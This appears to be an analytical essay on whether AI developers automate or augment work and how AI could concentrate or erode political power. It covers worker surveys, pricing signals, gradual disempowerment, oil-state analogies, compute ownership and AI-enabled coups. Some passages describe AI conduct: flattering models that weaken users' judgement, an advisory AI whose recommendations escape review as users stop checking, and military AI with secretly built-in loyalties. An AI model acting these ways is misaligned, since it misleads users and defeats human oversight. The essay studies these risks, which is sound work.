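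Workers favoured automation for 46.1 percent of the tasks. The most common reason, given in 69 percent of the favourable responses, was that it would free time for more valuable work. Attitudes varied a lot between sectors. Workers in arts, design and media favoured automating only 17 percent of tasks. Many workers whom automation might threaten therefore want some of it, as long as it takes over the tasks they would choose to give up.

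The researchers also asked workers how much human involvement each task needed, on a scale from 1 (the AI handles it alone) to 5 (the AI needs continuous human involvement). The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary. The experts thought AI could handle most of the work alone in 16 occupations, including computer programming.

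Shao and colleagues then sorted the tasks into four zones:

| | AI is capable | AI is not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want automation** | Green light | Research opportunity |
| **Workers don't want automation** | Red light | Low priority |

To see what investors fund, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match the tasks to descriptions of companies backed by Y Combinator, a well-known investor in young start-ups. Forty-one percent of the matches were in the red-light and low-priority zones, which they call a critical mismatch.

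The start-ups look mostly indifferent to what workers want, which is worrying enough, but they don't appear to be seeking out the tasks workers most want to keep. If the zones divide at the same point as the 46.1 percent figure, about 54 percent of tasks are ones workers don't want automated. Start-ups that ignored workers' wishes completely would then have about 54 percent of their matches among those tasks, more than the actual 41 percent. Shao and colleagues also found no significant difference between the zones in the number of companies per task.

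The matches also show which tasks a company's product concerns, but not whether the product automates them. A start-up in the red-light zone might sell an assistant to people who enjoy their work and want to do it better. The five occupations with the most matches were all in computing or business analysis, so founders may be building for the kind of work they know. The experts judged the AI of early 2025. As agents improve, tasks move from the low-priority zone to the red-light zone even if workers' preferences and start-ups' products stay the same.

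### How much a statement reveals

A statement is most informative when a developer with a different aim would be unlikely to make it. Suppose half of all developers mostly augment work and half mostly automate it. If 90 percent of the augmenters and 70 percent of the automators claim to empower people, the claim should raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance that a developer is an augmenter from 50 percent to only 56 percent. Suppose also that 10 percent of the automators announce that they want to automate all work, but only 1 percent of the augmenters do, because few companies would choose to offend so many people if they didn't mean it. A developer that made this announcement would have a 91 percent chance of being an automator. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Mechanize's statement is more informative than Altman's.

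Even Mechanize could benefit from its bluntness, because its ambition may attract the labs it sells to and the engineers it recruits. Thinking Machines has a different commercial reason to emphasise people. Semafor's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines previews interaction models* describes the company's challenge as attracting users away from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could easily copy a better voice product. A smaller company may choose augmentation partly because larger ones have neglected it. The aim could still be sincere, but it might change if the niche disappeared.

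Executives' warnings about jobs are hard to use as evidence of intent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, when the company was already selling a coding agent. The warning may be a sincere attempt to prepare the public. It is also a claim to employers that such products can do a junior employee's work. Either way, it is a forecast that someone who hoped to prevent the job losses could also make.

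Investors can change what a company builds even if its stated mission stays the same. According to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, Thinking Machines has discussed raising at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. For new investors to earn 10 percent a year from a $40 billion valuation, the company would have to be worth about $104 billion after ten years. If its customisation tools can't support that value, it will be tempted to sell employers a way to cut their wage bill.

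OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form meant to limit this kind of pressure. Directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. But in Delaware, where both companies are registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so a worker who loses her job to an AI agent cannot. The legal form also doesn't specify whether the benefit should come from automation or augmentation, so it can't help a forecaster tell the two companies apart.

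*AI Governance*, from the investment firm Variant, suggests that a company's mission becomes informative when it conflicts with the company's financial interests. Anthropic had called for a way to slow or pause frontier AI development, which would also have held its competitors in place while it was ahead. When the mission and the financial interests favor the same action, an observer can't tell which one the company is following. It would be more revealing if a developer turned down a large contract because the customer planned to dismiss the people the developer's tool was meant to help, but such decisions rarely become public.

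Six companies would be too few to settle the matter even if all their decisions were public. With six observations, a correlation between aims and products has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual level. If the true correlation were 0.6, a study this small would detect it only about one time in four. The companies also share staff, investors and probably suppliers, so they provide less evidence than six unrelated ones would. Thinking Machines and humans& are too new to show whether they will keep their aims through a bad year.

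### Better signs of orientation

Prices, training targets and default settings are harder to fake than a mission statement, because changing them costs a developer money or performance.

| Sign | Suggests automation | Suggests augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | The customer pays for each task the AI finishes alone | The customer pays for each person who uses the tool |
| Training targets | The model gains only by finishing the task | The model also gains when its user does better work |
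| Default settings | The agent continues unless someone stops it | The agent asks before decisions that need judgement |
| Control of personal models | The employer keeps the model when a worker leaves | The worker takes it to the next job |

A developer's pricing can indicate whether it gains from automating work. Suppose an airline pays one developer $50 a month for each of 100 mechanics who use its assistant, or $5,000 in total. If the airline cuts 20 mechanics, the developer loses $1,000 a month. Another developer charges $1 for each repair report that its agent completes without a mechanic, and the airline buys 5,000 a month. Both developers earn the same today, but only the second gains when mechanics do less. Pricing is an imperfect sign, since the first developer could recover its loss by charging $62.50 per mechanic. It is a weaker sign when developers charge by the amount of text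 a model processes, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when businesses connect their own software, because a long discussion with a mechanic can cost as much as an unattended task.

Training targets should give the earliest warning because they shape a model before it goes on sale. Labs seldom publish them in detail, but they could disclose what share of training tasks involve a person and whether a model loses points for asking a useful question. Forecasters can already see which results a company advertises. Inkling's launch included tests of agentic work, images and sound. That range makes sense for a general-purpose model, but it is weak evidence of a distinctive focus on collaboration.

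Default settings matter because many users never change them, and because people often accept what an agent proposes, as Anthropic found in its experiment with analysts. If an agent asks permission for every small step, its user may only learn to click "yes". A better sign of augmentation is whether the agent stops at the few decisions where the user's judgement could change the result, and gives her enough information to disagree.

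## Labour's bargaining power, concentrated power and gradual disempowerment

Knowing which developers want to automate work helps predict who will govern in 2056 only if workers' position affects who governs. That link cannot be tested with payroll records or usage logs. The argument for it is that people have power partly because employers and rulers need them.

### Replaceable workers and portable knowledge

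Suppose an hour of repairs is worth $100 to an airline, only one mechanic can do them, and she could earn $30 elsewhere. If she and the airline split the gain from working together equally, she gets $65. Now suppose a machine becomes available that could do the same repairs for $60. The airline could make $40 without her, so working together is worth only $30 more than what the two could make apart, and her pay falls to $45. If the machine's cost drops to $40, her pay falls to $35. Her pay falls both times even though the airline never buys the machine. A tool that raised the value of her hour to $120, but was useless without her, would instead have raised her pay to $75.

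Brynjolfsson extends this reasoning from pay to decisions. Most economically useful knowledge used to be in people's heads, and nobody could know more than a fraction of what a large business needed, so firms had to spread decisions among many people. An employer can't take a mechanic's experience from her or buy it outright, but once software contains that knowledge, a company can own, copy and centralise it. Economic power then concentrates, and those who hold it can use it to gain political power. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* similarly argues that if labour loses value, the resulting inequality will erode democratic institutions by giving elites more influence. Brynjolfsson calls the outcome a trap because people who have lost their leverage can't bargain for better terms.

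Being needed is not enough to make people powerful. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the work of enslaved people, who could not vote and were not paid. Workers have leverage only if they can refuse to work, change employers or organise, and whether they can depends on law and force as well as technology. Developers who aim to augment work could therefore keep workers necessary without giving them power. It is a separate question whether people who already have political power would lose it once nobody needed their work.

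### The analogy with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a fully automated economy to a rentier state, a country whose government gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. They argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power.

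A state's financial motive for educating its people could disappear, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a school costs the state $5 million and raises its pupils' lifetime earnings by $20 million. With a 30 percent tax on earnings, the state gets back $6 million, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue would build it. If AI does most of the work and schooling adds only $4 million to earnings, the state gets back $1.2 million, and only a government that values its people for some other reason would build the school.

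Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They expect the curse to be taking hold when other countries' revenue looks more like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. But Norway is a healthy democracy, so revenue alone can't be a reliable warning sign.

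The evidence on oil itself is mixed. Ross's review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable and increases some kinds of corruption. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Haber and Menaldo, had followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no sign that resources hold back democracy. Most earlier studies had compared countries over a few decades, so they could have attributed to oil the effects of older differences between countries, such as weak institutions.

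In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil's relationship with democracy depends on the period. No country produced even $100 of oil per person a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic about as often as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so more than twice as often as producers, or five times as often if producers are defined as countries with at least $500 of oil per person.

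Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated its contracts. Rulers could then cut taxes and reward supporters without asking much of the public. This is the more convincing account because it explains both Haber and Menaldo's result and the later pattern. It is not conclusive, since many oil producers are in the Middle East and the democratic wave around 1990 was strongest elsewhere.

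If the same mechanism applies to AI, taxing AI profits to support people without jobs carries a political risk, because it gives the state revenue that doesn't depend on those people's work. Oil began to obstruct democracy under the same condition. However, Andersen and Ross studied whether autocracies become democratic, not whether democracies collapse. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

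When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable civil service. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, which uses both Norway and the Congo as examples, fairly objected that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions made the difference. Economic explanations matter too. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, asks whether resource booms do harm by raising the exchange rate and making other industries less competitive.

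Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. Both were very poor in the 1970s, each kept the same autocrat for decades, and both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, explain such differences partly by the threat of revolt, which led some rulers to spend more on welfare. So people whose work a ruler doesn't need can still get hospitals and schools if the ruler fears them.

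Drago and Laine reply that a frightened ruler may return to repression later, and that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove the fear. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* raises a similar concern about the combination of surveillance, autonomous armies and an economy that needs less human labour. Unlike an oil state, an AI state might not need people to guard its rulers. In another respect, AI could be a weaker curse than oil. AI companies have to keep spending to stay ahead of each other, and if competition is strong enough, customers will receive much of the gain instead of the companies or the state.

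### Three systems that run on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a broader argument than either Brynjolfsson or Drago and Laine. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also need human work and thought to run, which limits how badly they can treat people. AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

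Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US economic output, and most people earn the money they spend by working. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere, and production shifts to serve whoever receives it. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect machines to acquire, which speeds up the change. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

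Until now, culture has spread only through people. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems produce, select and pass on most cultural material, an idea could spread widely even if it harmed people. Relative disempowerment might not look like decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states.

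Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can use discretion when a rule is cruel. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for an educated population helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies. If AI did the work that governments now need people to do, elections might continue while politicians relied on AI models to propose, draft and explain laws.

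These changes can reinforce each other. Suppose airlines automate most of their mechanics' jobs. The mechanics' union loses members and can no longer fund political campaigns, while the airlines spend some of their savings lobbying against limits on automation and advertising to make it seem normal. Weaker rules and friendlier public opinion then help other industries automate. The tobacco industry used its money to influence laws and attitudes for decades. Remedies can also move the problem instead of solving it, because mechanics supported by the state would depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

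Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it. An airline automates because its rivals do, a minister consults an AI model because it is faster than the civil service, and a lonely person turns to an AI companion because it seems more patient than a human one. A forecaster who correctly concluded that no developer wants to disempower anyone would therefore still know very little about whether it will happen.

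### Votes without jobs

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes at length how people could lose influence but does not estimate how strong each effect is. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also react against what they fear, and they can do so before it happens. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives, so a smooth, gradual loss of power is unlikely.

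*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggests that voters might block an economic boom that would enrich a small elite and have no place for them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents. It considers the objection that these corporations would accumulate resources and could leave AIs in control of a large part of the economy, and replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

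The situation of retired people is evidence for this reply. They do little paid work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. But workers expect to retire too, and a government that stopped paying pensions would have to rely on police officers whose parents had just lost their income. It isn't clear that votes would protect people as well if nearly everyone did little paid work and the police were machines.

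Kulveit and colleagues would accept that people may try to resist, but they worry that each step of automation makes resistance harder, because people have less money to organise with and employers lose less when workers strike. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a backlash would come while firms still need most of their workers. After that, people could no longer use strikes and would have to rely on their votes and whatever protects those votes.

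### Power for a few people or for nobody

*Gradual Disempowerment* is less convincing in its claim that everyone would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that makes the most detailed case against it, accepts that most people could lose their influence but expects a small group to keep theirs. People own the capital, so if AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the owners. Even if AI systems do earn wages, governments could tax them and give the money to people. The notes also point out that only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most important governments. With truthful AI advisers, these people would see their own loss of power coming and have good reason to cooperate to prevent it.

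According to the notes, total disempowerment in a world where AI does what its users want is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't. That estimate is a guess after a couple of days' thought, but the reasoning behind it is sound within its limits. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also focuses on concentration, and treats AI breaking democratic institutions as an unlikely but very damaging outcome. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, models how automation could hurt even its owners economically, by shrinking the middle class whose spending supports mass consumption.

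Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems could come to own property. Suppose AI-run businesses with no human owners start with 1 percent of the world's capital, earn a 20 percent return each year and reinvest all of it. People own the other 99 percent and earn the same return but spend half of it, so their capital grows by 10 percent a year. The AI-run businesses would hold about 12 percent of all capital after 30 years and half after 53. If the law never allowed businesses without human owners, the share held by such businesses would stay at zero.

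But legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. The British government acts in the name of a king who decides very little, and shareholders may end up in a similar position if they can't follow what their AI-run companies do. The English landed aristocracy also owned capital, yet entrepreneurs overtook it during the industrial revolution. Kulveit and colleagues take this example from the writer Beren Millidge, but it supports the critic as much as it supports them, because the aristocracy lost its power to other people.

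The notes also describe a scenario in which everyone loses power. About 20 companies in several rival blocs develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for sale. Customers prefer models that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People come to accept that AI systems pursue aims of their own, and those who object deploy less AI and fall behind. The argument that leaders would cooperate assumes there are few competitors, but this scenario depends on there being many. Breaking up a dominant AI company could therefore reduce the risk that a small group rules but raise the risk that everyone loses control.

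A single measure of human influence would not distinguish concentrated power from widely shared power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency by a number from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), and leaves open how that influence is distributed. A dictator with an obedient AI army might score well, since a human would be firmly in charge. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. By that standard, a country whose citizens could still vote out their government and take back control of its AI systems would not be permanently disempowered, even if nobody had a job.

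Spreading ownership would help prevent rule by a few. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys how different policies would affect inequality as AI develops from a tool into a replacement for all essential work. For example, if capital receives 80 percent of national income and a public fund owns half the capital, the fund could distribute 40 percent of national income equally among citizens. But citizens who depend on the fund need a way to remove whoever runs it.

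### An AI representative for everyone

Personal AI might give citizens some of that protection. If everyone had their own AI model that did what they wanted, it could read proposed laws, negotiate with employers and warn its owner about bad bargains. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such delegates, and Workshop Labs was building something similar.

*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a post by a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that giving each person an AI representative would help but not be enough, because companies and states would have AI too. In its hypothetical example, individuals start with 60 percent of the power to act in the world, and companies and states with 20 percent each. If AI then makes individuals twice as capable, and companies and states five times as capable because they can pay for more computing power, everyone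 can do more than before, but individuals' share falls to 37.5 percent.

A person can already lose a lawsuit to a company with better lawyers, and the post argues that AI would make this imbalance worse. At present a company relies on human thinking, so one clever opponent can sometimes outwit it, but a cheap AI model is unlikely to outwit an expensive one. A company's AI systems can also share information and pursue one goal, while the representatives of a million people would each pursue a different one.

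One reader of the post proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative and let the representatives debate in a kind of giant parliament. This would remove the advantage of wealth in the debate, but only a government already on its citizens' side would set up such a parliament and follow its decisions. The post similarly concludes that people would need both good personal AI and a state designed to protect their influence. If that is right, a developer of personal AI can strengthen citizens within a working democracy but can't make up for the lack of one.

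### Signs of disempowerment in 2026

Personal AI protects people's influence only if they keep using their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that people aren't doing so. It searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

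The most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones. Some users asked for complete romantic messages dozens of times and apparently sent them unchanged. Others said they regretted sending messages that did not sound like them.

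Two further results are more worrying for developers who want to empower people. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated these cases more favourably than the average conversation. A developer that trains its model to please users could therefore weaken their judgement while sincerely trying to help them. Sharma and colleagues don't know what caused the increase, which may reflect a change in who leaves feedback. They also mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a user did next.

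These findings are about individuals, so they are only indirect evidence about who governs. Sharma and colleagues connect the two by suggesting that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their human members mostly approve what the AI proposes, important work could drift away from what people value even while people are still doing it.

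*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models how an AI system that can only give advice gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. In an invented example, a manager at first checks 90 percent of an AI adviser's recommendations, and each month of good advice reduces that share by a tenth. After a year she checks about 25 percent, so a bad recommendation is 7.5 times as likely to get past her. A safety test at launch would have missed this, because the adviser's influence comes from long use rather than any single answer.

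Nobody has yet measured disempowerment across a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output separately from that of labour and other capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether citizens can understand it. These measures would test the argument much better than developers' statements, though complex legislation would not prove that AI holds power.

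### What an augmenting developer could change

Developers who aim to augment work could affect when people lose their economic importance, which jobs go first, or whether the loss happens at all. The effect on timing is the best supported. Norway's experience suggests that a country does better if it has strong institutions before the oil money arrives. Korinek argues that steering AI gives time to set up public stakes in AI companies. The same argument applies to political rights, since workers who stay valuable for another ten years can demand limits on surveillance and secure voting rights while they can still strike. But they have to use that time, and workers who are doing well out of AI may see little reason to demand anything.

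The order in which jobs are automated could matter even more. Imagine a country with 1,000 workers on equal pay, 10 of whom are soldiers or police officers. If machines replace those 10, labour's share of national income falls only from 60 to 59.4 percent, but the ruler no longer needs anyone's agreement to use force. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) ranks the dangers differently, treating mass automation of labour and rising inequality as the main threats to democracy and military automation as a contributing one. Both rankings could be right at different stages, since inequality can weaken a democracy gradually, while an automated army makes the damage hard to reverse.

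AI that augments workers can also concentrate power. If it lets one secret police officer watch as many people as 100 could before, the ruler needs the loyalty of only a hundredth as many officers for the same amount of surveillance, even though each officer is more productive and probably better paid. A developer's rules on surveillance and military use may therefore predict who holds political power better than whether it wants to help mechanics or replace them.

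The end state is the hardest thing for developers to influence. If AI eventually does every job more cheaply than people and competition forces firms to use it, developers will at most have delayed this. The delay could still have a lasting effect if citizens used it to secure rights and ownership that survived the loss of their jobs. The outcome in 2056 would then depend on what citizens and governments did with the delay, which can't be predicted from a developer's intent.

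## Routes to concentrated power that do not depend on replacing workers

If every developer built only tools that kept workers valuable, workers would keep the leverage that comes from being needed. But a few people could still gain control of much of the economy or the state, even while most people had jobs. They might own the best AI models or the chips that run them, pull far ahead by using AI to do AI research, or command AI systems that replace loyal soldiers.

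### A few large suppliers

Training a model costs the same however many customers use it, which favours large suppliers. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on training, and each task their models do costs another 50 cents in computing. The developer that sells 10 billion tasks breaks even at $1.50 a task, while the one that sells 1 billion has to charge $10.50. The larger developer has this advantage whether its models help workers or replace them.

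*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* adds a feedback effect. Companies with more computing power can build better models, which attract more customers, whose payments fund more computing power.

The largest suppliers are growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that this was 1.7 times OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter, which puts OpenAI's at about $10 billion. The AI newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantial suppliers of closed models, which customers can use through a service but cannot download.

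But a large supplier can lose ground within weeks. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below what the company had expected. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) attributes this partly to customers' poor opinion of its newest model. 虎嗅网 reports a 5.9 percent share of API spending after that release, compared with 23.9 percent after the release of GPT-6 in September. OpenAI also reversed a decision to stop supplying models to Cursor, which makes a programming assistant.

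These figures suggest that a few very large companies are competing hard and that none controls the market yet. A small company would have difficulty joining them. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter. Very few companies could survive a loss that large.

### Why a short lag keeps prices down

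Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, which limits what the developers of closed models can charge. Suppose the value of what the best models can do doubles every year, and a closed model does a job worth $10 to an airline. An open model that is three months behind does the job to a standard worth

$10 × 0.5^(3/12) ≈ $8.41.

Patience (2026) writes in *Edition 15* that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Without the open model, the airline would pay up to $10 for the closed one. If the open model costs $1 to run, the airline gains $7.41 from using it, so it will pay at most $2.59 for the closed one.

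Open-weight models currently lag closed ones by about three months. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months.

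The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months when the questions are public but 8 to 10 months when they are private. Developers can train models on public questions, even by accident, which would make open models look better than they are. Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

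Some evidence suggests that competition is holding prices down. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on a widely used index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But usage grew enough that total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

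The same lag would matter much more if progress sped up. Suppose the value of what models can do doubled every month and the open model was still three months behind. When the closed model did a job worth $10, the open model's version would be worth $1.25. After paying $1 to run the open model, the airline would gain 25 cents, so the closed model's developer could charge up to $9.75, nearly four times the maximum at the slower pace.

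This assumes that the developers of open models would not use AI to catch up. It also assumes that airlines always benefit from a better model, but for many jobs, such as writing repair reports, a better model adds little once an open one does the job well. Interconnects reports that costs fall dramatically once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A closed developer therefore has pricing power mostly in the newest tasks, and faster progress would create more of those.

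### Who owns the chips

An open model gives people little independence if they can't get enough chips to run it. Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organisations host the model on their own machines. This spreads the model more widely, but much of the income goes to whoever owns data centres.

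Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will reach $770 billion in 2026 and exceed $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

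Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading lab was using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Lab | Best estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
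| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These five labs probably used less than half of the AI computing power then in operation, but that could change quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a deliberately simple scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the total and their computing power grows a third faster each year than the world's. They reach about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world built chips.

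For now, chip owners have considerable power over the labs. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and Nolan reports that the company blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for much of its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter. According to Epoch AI, it also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent computing power from SpaceXAI, a direct rival. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google as well, which puts it in a better position than a lab with only one supplier.

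*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* notes that competing AI models can depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. An airline choosing between models may therefore have less choice than it thinks. If five assistants for mechanics all run in one company's data centres, that company can raise costs for all of them. A small user may not need a data centre, though. Patience reports that Meta's open model Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers. That might be enough for a workshop's assistant, but not for running a million agents.

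### AI research inside one company

A developer can sell tools that help other companies' workers while using AI to replace its own researchers. This would affect only a few thousand people, so national employment figures would hardly change. But if AI improves AI research, the resulting models can improve it further, and the first company to benefit could pull away from its rivals. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar considers this one of the main ways AI could concentrate power.

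An invented example shows how a modest lead could become a large one. A leading lab takes 12 months to double what its AI can do, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path three months later.

| Month | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Rival as a share of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 84% |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 84% |
| 18 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 71% |
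| 21 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 22.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 | 35% |

The doublings could not go on like this, since capability would become infinite in month 24. Progress would slow because researchers need chips for experiments and the easiest improvements run out. The size of the lead depends on when that happens, which nobody knows. Hadshar accepts that the feedback may never start, or may fade and let other companies catch up. A rival could also buy access to the leader's AI and use it for its own research, unless the leader kept its best models to itself.

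At least one leading company, Anthropic, is counting on this feedback. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads its share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. This is good evidence of what Anthropic intends, but not of how strong the feedback will be.

Automated research could also concentrate power within a company. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Hadshar argues that leaders who can use AI for projects of this size no longer have to convince a large staff that the work is acceptable. Threatening to leave would also give employees no leverage if the company could do without them.

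In an extreme case, one company or country could outgrow everyone else. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. If a company that earned 1 percent grew by 50 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, it would earn half of the world's income after about 12 years and 99 percent after about 24. These assumptions are very demanding. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue, multiplied by four, is less than a tenth of 1 percent of world output, and the suppliers and customers of a company growing that fast would probably get richer too.

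### Seizing power with loyal AI systems

A small group that commanded AI soldiers and officials could try to seize power without the risk that people would refuse to help. Hadshar worries that military AI could obey a person instead of the law because officials designed it that way, someone secretly built in a loyalty, or an attacker gained control of it.

The historical record is fairly reassuring, since mature democracies have almost never had coups and few democracies have slid all the way into dictatorship. But every past coup required human support, so we can infer little from the record about a world in which coups don't. Armed forces would still have reason to be careful with weapons that might turn on them. And a group that took over one government would be far from controlling the world, since no single institution makes all the important decisions.

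The same company could sell assistants to mechanics and autonomous systems to an army. Forecasters should therefore ask who can give orders to military AI, whether important actions need several people's approval, and whether independent experts can check the systems for hidden loyalties. Hadshar considers these checks, along with better security inside AI companies, among the more promising safeguards. Both would be useful whether the developer aims to automate work or augment it.

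### How augmentation itself can concentrate power

An augmenting tool can let a few people do the work of many. Suppose 100 planners each draw up maintenance schedules for a different airline and charge $100,000 a year. A new AI tool lets each planner serve 20 airlines, so the five best planners offer to serve all 100 at half the old price. Each of the five now earns $1 million a year, and the other 95 have no customers. A person is still responsible for every schedule, and the tool has made the remaining planners 20 times as productive.

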